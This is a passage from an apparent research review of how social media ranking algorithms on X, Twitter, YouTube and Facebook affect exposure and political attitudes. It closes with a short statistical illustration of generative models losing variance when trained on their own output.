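| Values in posts by accounts they follow | 0.302 | About 60% |
| Values X amplified, all users | −0.150 | About 45% |
| Values X amplified, Democrats | −0.229 | About 42% |
| Values X amplified, Republicans | −0.041 | About 49% |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but X's selection from those accounts leaned slightly against those values. The selection matched users' values somewhat worse than chance for Democrats and almost exactly at chance for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore looks well supported, but the claim that X's selection goes against Republicans' values does not.

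Participants did not fully notice the mismatch. The values they thought X amplified correlated positively with their own values, at 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats.

The main results give one amplification figure per value for the whole sample. A single pattern that favours tradition and security would fit most Democrats worse than most Republicans, even if X had learned nothing from any individual's behaviour. The negative correlation alone therefore doesn't show that X learned what annoys each user.

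### Why a rare reaction might steer the feed

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what participants did during the 24 hours after the extension copied their feeds. The values in the posts that people liked and reposted matched their own fairly well, but the values in the posts they replied to did not:

| Reaction | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
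|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The researchers propose a feedback loop that could start when, for example, a Democrat who cares about tolerance replies to argue with a post attacking immigrants. X would log the reply as engagement, predict that this user will reply to similar posts, and show more of them. If the user argued with some of those too, X would have more evidence for the same prediction.

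Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, and this figure includes friendly replies as well as angry ones. They could still have a large effect because X gives them a high weight. Epstein and colleagues cite code from 2023 in which a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If every other reaction were a like, and X's predictions were right on average, replies would supply

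(6.8 × 27) / (6.8 × 27 + 93.2 × 1) = 66%

of the average post's score from these two reactions. In the code that X released in August 2026, a reply weighs ten times as much as a like, which brings the share down to 42%.

The evidence for the separate links of this loop is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| X promotes values that Democrats tend to rank low | Observed and replicated |
| Democrats reply to posts further from their values than the posts they like | Observed, but in few replies |
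| X gives a predicted reply more weight than a predicted like | Published by the company |
| These replies lead X to show more such posts | Inferred |
| The additional posts lead to more replies | Inferred |

The data include only 961 reactions to posts with value labels, from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, the comparison depends on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. A day of reactions is also too short to show a feed becoming more misaligned, as it would in a runaway loop. Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the mechanism causally and with more data.

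Another of the four routes could produce the same result. Across the platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. If X's model learns mainly from the shared training log, a Democrat could receive these posts without ever arguing with one. A user who stopped replying would improve their own feed only if their replies had caused the problem.

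In an interview for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Ziv Epstein said that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with, and declined to speculate further. Gault's opening line, that X's algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it", presents the inferred part of the loop as established. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the university's own summary, claims that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the study found this pattern only in Democrats' replies. Likes and reposts, which were far more common, went to posts that matched people's values.

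Gault also reports how Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, described the reply predictor. Bier said that X later gave posts by a user's friends a 15-fold boost, but he gave no data on its effect. If the boost multiplies a post's whole score, a friend's post with a score of 0.01 would rank above a stranger's post with a score of 0.14. That would replace many arguments with strangers, but a friend's infuriating posts would get the same boost as their holiday photographs. Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds in 2024, so the study cannot show whether the change weakened the loop.

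### Tweets people react to and tweets they want

Someone who cares about tradition may still not want to read about it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about particular tweets rather than their broad values. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

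The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (s.d.). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 s.d. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 s.d. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%.

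Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side after reading tweets the algorithm selected, and slightly better about their own. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but happier too. Milli and colleagues had expected less anger, sadness and anxiety, reasoning that a platform that tests its ranking for user retention would favour content that leaves people in a good mood.

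For each tweet, the survey also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological tweets, a very small difference, but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed.

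Behaviour and survey answers are both imperfect signs of what people want. Someone may reply to a post out of irritation, and people may give survey answers that make them look good, which is why economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. They had to balance several aims, such as trustworthiness and relevance, which a yes or no to each tweet does not capture.

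Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by their answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new feed. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

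Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen an echo chamber while making it more pleasant. The engagement-based ranking, by contrast, increased exposure to both opponents and hostility. It took 16% of its political tweets from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%.

The small pool may have exaggerated the problem, because Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the 20 tweets and polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The results also depended on how the program broke ties. If a reader wants 14 of the 20 tweets, all 14 score 1 and the program must drop four. When Milli and colleagues broke such ties by avoiding hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

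Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found more signs of like-minded selection among left-leaning users. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified tweets by far-left accounts they followed by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). The estimate for right-leaning accounts they followed was −11.2%, but its interval, from −32.8% to 12.4%, includes zero. These results cover only accounts that participants already followed, so a feed could favour like-minded accounts among these and still add tweets by strangers from the other side.

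Milli and colleagues' results are strong evidence about which tweets Twitter's ranking selected and how people felt immediately after reading them. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, and labels from GPT-4 led to similar conclusions about the tweets. However, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them. A reaction to one tweet also does not establish a lasting change in attitude.

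Earlier recommendations also influence the chronological feed, as in Morosini and colleagues' audit of X. According to QUT, an Australian university, an experiment on X found that the algorithm led people to follow more right-leaning accounts, and that people kept following those accounts after returning to a chronological feed. Comparing the algorithmic and chronological feeds on a single day misses this effect.

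### Twitter's own comparison group

Twitter could make a larger comparison than any outside team. For years it kept a randomly chosen group of accounts, including nearly two million daily active ones, on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group to study how the algorithmic feed changed the reach of political content. The study compared the group with 4% of all other accounts and covered tweets by 3,634 elected politicians in seven countries, according to Silicon Republic's *Twitter algorithm amplifies right-wing voices, study finds*.

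Like Morosini and colleagues, they expressed amplification as a percentage increase over the chronological feed, but they compared the proportion of each group that saw a party's tweets, not the share of posts in each feed. According to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*, someone counted as having seen a tweet if at least half of its area was on screen for at least half a second.

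People who scroll further see more tweets of every kind, so a ranking that keeps them on the platform longer can amplify all parties at once. The difference in amplification between parties is therefore more informative than the amplification of any one party.

In all of the seven countries except Germany, Twitter amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Huszár and colleagues also analysed 6.2 million articles shared on Twitter in the United States and found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning news sources. They found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderates.

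Twitter assigned the accounts at random, so differences in users' tastes cannot explain the result. The study is strong evidence that Twitter's personalised feed changed the balance of political exposure, but it doesn't explain why. Right-wing politicians may have written tweets that attracted more reactions, which a model trained to predict reactions would promote regardless of their politics. The corresponding authors used Twitter email addresses, and another author was a paid consultant to the company, although the finding did not favour it. Twitter has since changed its owner, its name and its ranking model, so the result is now mainly historical.

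### The case that demand comes first

Critics have often blamed YouTube's recommendations for drawing viewers to extreme videos. The company has attributed 70% of viewing time to recommendations. That figure includes time spent on recommended videos from channels the viewer already subscribes to, so it does not show how much people would have watched without the recommendations.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2020) analysed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. If recommendations quickly pull people towards extremes, videos should become more extreme over a viewing session, but the researchers found no such trend, to the left or to the right. People who watched far-right videos also visited far-right pages elsewhere on the web, and Liu and colleagues note that many of the views came through links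 on other sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewers' preferences mattered more than YouTube's recommendations.

These records are good evidence against rapid, widespread drift within sessions, but weaker evidence about slow changes or small groups. If one person in a thousand became radicalised through recommendations, that would be about 310 people in this sample, too few to change an average trend.

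Browsing records also show only the pages people visited. If a viewer goes from a video about free speech to one by a white nationalist, the log contains both addresses but not whether YouTube recommended the second video, or how prominently. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) used a browser extension to record recommendations as well as viewing. Viewers of alternative and extremist channels in that study were often subscribers or came through outside links. Liu and colleagues report that watching these channels was also associated with hostile sexism.

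A subscription is a better sign of demand than a single view, because subscribing is a deliberate choice. But the evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that YouTube introduced the subscriber to the channel, as Liu and colleagues point out. A person could find a channel through one recommendation, subscribe, and then visit it directly for years, so the recommendation would account for only one of several hundred views.

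The wider literature looks less favourable to YouTube. *Systematic review* (2022), which covers studies of YouTube's recommendations, lists seven on extremist content, six of which implicate the recommender. One found that users could reach extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. This shows that such a path exists, but not how many people take it. In a study that tracked real viewing, 9.2% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel. That figure includes both people who looked for the channel and people who came across it, so it doesn't support either side by itself.

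### What reactions teach people who post

Most of these records concern readers, but a ranking can also influence the people who write posts. De Pasquale and colleagues described creators who adapt to whatever gets reactions. To show that this happens, researchers need evidence that a kind of post gets more reactions, that creators respond to those reactions, and that the ranking causes some of the effect.

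Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the U.S. Congress. Attacks on the other party drew far more engagement than posts about the members' legislative achievements, which gives politicians a clear incentive to attack. This does not establish that any politician became more aggressive as a result. It also does not separate the audience's preferences from the effect of the platform's ranking, since posts shown to more people usually collect more likes.

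Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with a simple rule:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (reward received − old expectation)

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the politician learns. Suppose the politician expects 100 likes from any post, but attacks get 300. With a at 0.1, the politician expects 120 likes from an attack after posting one, and about 182 after posting five. Posts about legislation, which still get 100, now look less worthwhile than attacks.

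*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* tested whether reward learning models, first developed to explain animal behaviour, also explain how people post. The models accounted for behaviour in four large online datasets. An additional experiment varied how often people received rewards, which changed how long they waited before posting again. The experiment is good causal evidence that social rewards affect when people post, but less direct evidence about what they choose to say.

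The same article mentions the argument that likes also encourage people to express moral outrage. Brady and colleagues, whom Milli and colleagues cite, give a reason why ranking might strengthen this effect. People pay particular attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and algorithms built to hold attention tend to promote it. An outraged post would then reach more people and earn more likes, giving its author more reason to write another. Each step is plausible, but followers also like outraged posts in a chronological feed, so evidence that people learn from likes does not by itself prove that ranking changed anyone's behaviour.

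### Supply can change while beliefs stay the same

Political scientist Kevin Munger argues on his blog that the audience's effect on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that when a ranking rewards some messages over others, people learn what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available to read. In Clementson's view, this is how public information can be seriously harmed even if the evidence of short-term persuasion is weak or mixed.

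The mix of posts can change even if no one learns to post differently. Suppose half of the people who post about politics mostly attack opponents and half mostly explain policies. If 2% of the attackers and 6% of the explainers stop posting each month because too few people see their posts, attackers will make up about 73% of those remaining after two years. Readers may hold the same opinions as before, but they will have fewer explanations to choose from.

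Tracking data fit the first half of Clementson's argument, that beliefs may change little. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined surveys with records of online activity in two large panels, one on the 2020 American election and one on the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett measured use of each platform, not exposure to a particular ranking, and could have missed a small effect.

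Comparing individual readers can miss a large change in what people post. Suppose attacks made up 20% of political posts before a platform introduced engagement ranking and make up 40% now because posters adapted. If researchers move some readers to a chronological feed, those readers might see 40% attacks while everyone else sees 50%. The measured effect is 10 percentage points, but readers with the ranked feed see 30 points more attacks than they would have before ranking was introduced. The comparison misses the other 20 points because both groups read posts by the same people.

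In his commentary, Clementson proposes a mechanism but does not measure the size of its effect. The evidence that rewards affect posting is stronger than the evidence that ranking has transformed what people post, since wars, elections and the arrival of new users also change what people post. To isolate the effect of ranking, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including both posters and readers, and track what they write for long enough that they have time to adapt.

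## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Random assignment removes the main weakness of records of real use, which mix the effect of a ranking with users' own tastes. Researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds and later compare their opinions. They can also calculate how large a difference chance alone might produce. If 20% of users hold some opinion, each group has 600 people and the feed has no effect, the groups will be within about 4.5 percentage points of each other in 95% of draws. A larger gap is good evidence that the feed changed people's answers. Unlike laboratory participants, these people use their own accounts for days or months as part of their ordinary lives.

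Such an experiment still captures only part of the feedback loop. The platform keeps responding to each participant's own history, but there are too few participants to change the shared training log or the supply of posts much. Meta's main feed experiment in 2020 had more than 20,000 Facebook participants, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports 208 million active American adults on Facebook whose politics Meta could estimate, so there was about one participant for every 10,000 of these users.

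The model therefore kept learning almost entirely from other people's reactions. As Milli and colleagues point out, the 2020 experiment also did not cover how ranking affects what people post. It did not show how participants affected people outside the study either, for example by passing on different posts to their friends.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 American presidential election, Meta agreed to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. They recruited volunteers in August 2020 through invitations at the top of users' feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group had the chronological feed, while a control group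 kept the usual one. Participants answered up to five surveys.

Iyer reports that the change reduced content from like-minded sources from 53.7% of the Facebook feed to 48.1%, and content from the other political side from 20.7% to 18.7%. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. People also spent much less time on the two platforms, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

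Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the news or political participation, including turnout. They suggest that three months may have been too short. They also point out that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends who had algorithmic feeds.

The result applies to the whole package of changes. Less incivility might have reduced hostility while more untrustworthy content increased it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Two related experiments on Facebook made narrower changes. One removed reshared posts, which cut the share of news from untrustworthy sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but did not detectably change polarization. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced content from like-minded sources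 by about a third for 23,377 users and had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes. One possible reason for both findings is that politics was a small part of what people saw on Facebook, so even a large change in political content changed the feed only slightly.

A chronological feed is also an awkward alternative to test on a platform that people have used with ranking for years. A Tech Policy Press commentary on the project, *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election*, notes that users follow pages and join groups on the assumption that a ranking will filter out most of the posts from them. Without ranking, the most active posters dominate the feed. A null result for a chronological feed does not mean that a better ranking would also have had no effect.

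Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, reports that Meta and the survey organisation NORC collected the data, Meta wrote the code that first processed the platform records, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text. The academics therefore controlled the conclusions but depended on Meta for information about what the platform was doing.

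### The emergency changes

Meta was changing the platform during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that it made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Many aimed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The changes altered the algorithmic feed shown to the control group, and therefore the experiment's baseline.

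Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to track views of news from more than a thousand sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower than usual. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

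A rough calculation shows how much. Set the chronological feed's untrustworthy content at 100, so that the algorithmic feed's was 59.1. If the emergency changes had reduced the second figure by 24% throughout the study, the usual algorithm would have produced

59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8

which is 22% less than the chronological feed. If the reduction began on 3 November and so covered 51 of the study's 91 days, the usual algorithm's figure would be about 68, or 32% less. The emergency changes might therefore account for between a fifth and a half of the gap, but on these figures Facebook's usual ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

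The calculation combines two different measures. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for factual reporting. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation could have distorted their estimate, and that the drop they measured only partly overlapped in time with the experiment.

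The public knows little about what the 63 changes did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One was "proportional demotion", which reduced a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the estimated probability that it broke the rules, so a post rated 30% likely to be hate speech lost 30% of its distribution. Meta withdrew several of the measures while the experiment was still running. On 30 November it stopped demoting posts that matched keywords about voter fraud, and in early December it ended the proportional demotions.

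Jackson reports that the original authors stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more complicated than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original authors had also written that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to press coverage reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal did not think a correction was warranted, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time.

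Bagchi and colleagues' criticism applies most directly to the results on exposure, but it also limits what can be concluded from the null result for attitudes. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with a ranking that Meta had temporarily made stricter, so their experiment cannot show how a chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's ordinary ranking.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

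Nearly everyone in the Meta experiment already had an algorithmic feed, so Guess and colleagues could only test the effect of removing it. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* to test the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off, without needing X's cooperation.

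The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. YouGov randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks, between July and September 2023. The final sample was 4,965 people, in four groups:

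| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Share of Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching on the algorithm moved opinion in a conservative direction. The priority people gave to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). People were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). On an index combining all the questions about policy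 and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

The effects are modest, with wide margins of error. Among 580 people, 5.5 points is about 32 people. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

The algorithm changed some opinions about current issues, but neither switching it on nor switching it off significantly changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization (hostility toward the other side). For people who switched it on, the combined measure of the two fell by 0.004 standard deviations.

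Switching the algorithm off changed none of the three opinions by more than about one point. But a significant result in one group and a null result in another do not prove that the two groups responded differently. If the algorithm's effect were fully reversible, the effect of switching it on and the effect of switching it off would add up to zero. On the combined index they add up to

0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 s.d.

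and the published p-values imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be chance. For the question about Trump alone, the same calculation gives an interval that includes zero.

Everything depends on analysing the two starting groups separately. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered the experiment in advance, with political attitudes among the main outcomes and a target of about 6,000 Americans. The public part of the registration compares people assigned to the two feeds and does not mention a split by the feed they had used before. Without the split, the average effect of being on the algorithmic feed would be about

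0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 = 0.017 s.d.

which a study of this size cannot distinguish from zero. The split makes sense, because telling people to keep the feed they already have changes nothing for them. It also means that the evidence for a political effect comes from about 1,200 people, and it would be more convincing if another experiment had repeated it.

### Why the effect might last

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed shows users posts from accounts they don't already follow, and they start following some of them. They still follow those accounts when they return to a chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off does not undo its effect.

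There is good evidence for the first step, that the algorithm changes what users see. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that volunteers would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

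The evidence on following is weaker. Among people who started with the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who were not. Each group had about 270 people, so the difference is about ten people. Following of liberal accounts did not change significantly.

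The extension recorded both feeds for each volunteer, so Gauthier and colleagues could also check what people on the algorithmic feed would have seen in the chronological one. After seven weeks with the algorithm, about 24% of the posts in people's chronological feeds came from conservative accounts, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched. The difference was 9.0 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 15.5), a relative increase of 60%. The two groups' chronological feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment. The result supports the idea that a recommendation can keep influencing a feed after the recommender is switched off, though only 599 people across all four groups ran the extension at the end.

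It is less clear that the new accounts caused the change in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feeds, but not whom people followed. Someone might become more conservative first and then look for conservative accounts. The share of people who followed any conservative account also rose by only 3.7 percentage points, while the share with a positive view of Zelensky fell by 7.4. Even if every new follower had changed their mind about him, about half of the shift would need another explanation, such as the algorithmic feed itself or existing followers of conservative accounts adding more.

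The study also had no group that switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have tested persistence directly. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from people who had used the algorithmic feed before the study and did not change when they left it. In the table above, the three groups that had used the algorithm at some point gave very similar answers, as expected if its influence persists. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably seen the algorithmic one before, since it was the default. If the algorithm's influence always lasted, it should still have affected them somewhat when the experiment began. Perhaps they had left the algorithmic feed early, or the algorithm had begun to promote different accounts by 2023.

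Another explanation is that different kinds of people chose the two feeds. Those who chose the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often college graduates, and they used X more. Reweighting the groups to match on these traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still explain it. People who want control over their feed, for example, might react differently to being switched to an algorithmic one. This objection affects only the comparison between the two starting groups. Within each group, a random draw decided who switched, so the finding that the algorithm moved the opinions of people who had avoided it does not depend on their reasons for doing so.

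Gauthier and colleagues relied on self-reports to check whether most participants had stayed on their assigned feed. About 85% said they had always or mostly done so, and the extension recorded 89% of its users on the right feed. People who ignore their assignment make the groups more alike, which would normally hide an effect rather than create one. About a fifth of the participants dropped out before the final survey, at nearly equal rates for the two assigned feeds, and the researchers' checks suggest that dropout did not produce the results.

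The experts who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the experiment rigorous. One of them, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán, noted that all the participants already used X often, so the study does not show how the algorithm affects new users. New users matter for the persistence argument because they do not yet follow any accounts.

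### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changes hundreds of things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which appeared in *Science* in November 2025. Participants kept X's algorithmic feed, but a browser extension intercepted it and reordered the posts before they appeared on screen, which took about three seconds.

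A language model scored every political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four counted as hostile. During the first three days, when the extension changed nothing, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

For the next seven days, the extension changed the feeds of half the participants. Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments at the same time in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants in total. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that X had shown to other participants. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

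| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure, compared with control group | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Showing people more hostile posts and showing them fewer had opposite effects, as expected if such posts cause hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, and also showed that people felt angrier and sadder with more hostile posts and less so with fewer. These differences in emotion were no longer significant in the final survey, the day after the experiment.

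The two changes in warmth are nearly equal, although one experiment removed almost all hostile posts and the other increased their number by less than a quarter. If warmth fell in proportion to exposure, the first result implies a drop of only about half a degree in the second experiment. The interval for the second result includes half a degree, so both results are compatible with a proportional effect. It is equally possible that the inserted posts had more influence because they came from outside the person's usual feed.

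Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree change with about three years of growing hostility between American parties. This gives a sense of scale, but the national trend consists of lasting changes, and nobody has measured whether this one lasted beyond the week. Participants also had to use X in a desktop browser and have at least 5% political content in their feeds. However, about three quarters said they had not noticed any change to their feeds, so few of them are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

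The experiment provides less evidence on whether X's own algorithm creates the problem. People reacted to political posts more than to other posts, so a ranking that rewards engagement would favour politics in general. But they did not react to hostile political posts more than to moderate ones. The experiment also found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. These data therefore do not directly support a loop in which hostility attracts engagement and engagement brings more hostility, although the posts did affect how people felt.

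### How far the results agree

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello writes that Piccardi and colleagues' findings appear to contradict those of the Meta experiment. In the same article, Walter Quattrociocchi thinks they can be reconciled, because adjusting a feed's political balance often does little, while targeting hostility has a measurable effect. The designs support Quattrociocchi's reading. Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed, which contained less incivility but more untrustworthy content, while Piccardi and colleagues isolated the effect of hostile posts. Changing several things in a feed at once can have no overall effect, even if one of those changes would have an effect on its own.

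Switching off the algorithmic feed did not measurably change political attitudes among Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 or X users in 2023. The experiments conflict only if we assume that switching the feed on would also have no effect, and the X experiment gives some reason to doubt that. Nobody has tested switching it on at Facebook, which would require users who had never had an algorithmic feed or had not had one for a long time.

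The platform could also explain the difference. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, almost half of the posts on X were political. On Facebook, posts with links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw during the 2020 election period. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, so a ranking on X has more political posts to reorder. To test this, researchers would need to make the same change on several platforms at once, as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) did with five alternative rankings and 9,386 users.

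Timing explains less of the difference between these results than it first seems to. People may be less likely to change their minds in the weeks before and after a presidential election, when Guess and colleagues ran their experiment, than in the summer of 2023, when Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs. But Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the summer before another presidential election. They measured feelings towards the other party, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found changes only in opinions on current issues, so no two of these experiments differ in timing alone.

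The choice of outcome is the hardest explanation to assess. Opinions about a new event, such as a criminal investigation, may be easier to change than party loyalty, and the X experiment is consistent with this. But this does not explain why Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarization in one week when seven weeks of X's full algorithm did not. One possible reason is that Piccardi and colleagues made a larger change to hostile content. Another is that Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization with party identification in a single measure, which could hide a small change in warmth. People may also have grown used to the new feed by the time Gauthier and colleagues surveyed them at the end of seven weeks, whereas Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people after one. An experiment that reordered hostile posts for several months, with the same survey questions every week,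 could distinguish between these possibilities.

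## Generative models trained on their own output

Experiments on live feeds do not cover what happens when generated text becomes training data. A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them using the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The researcher then draws 100 invented heights from this curve, fits a second curve to those, and repeats the process. Each curve is a tiny generative model, and every curve after the first is fitted only to the output of the one before.

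A sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one. With 100 heights, the fitted variance is therefore on average 99% of the variance of the curve they came from, and the loss compounds:

expected variance after t rounds = 0.99ᵗ × original variance

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variance is left on average. A typical run keeps only about 13%, but the variance happens to grow in a few runs, which raises the average. Statisticians often correct the estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. That keeps the average variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36%.

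Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of people more than one original standard deviation from the mean drops from 32% to 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away drops from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Text can lose rare material in a similar way. An expression that occurs in 1% of documents has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. For an expression that occurs in 10%, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. A model that only copies the frequencies in its sample cannot bring back an expression that is absent from it.

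### From a bell curve to a language model

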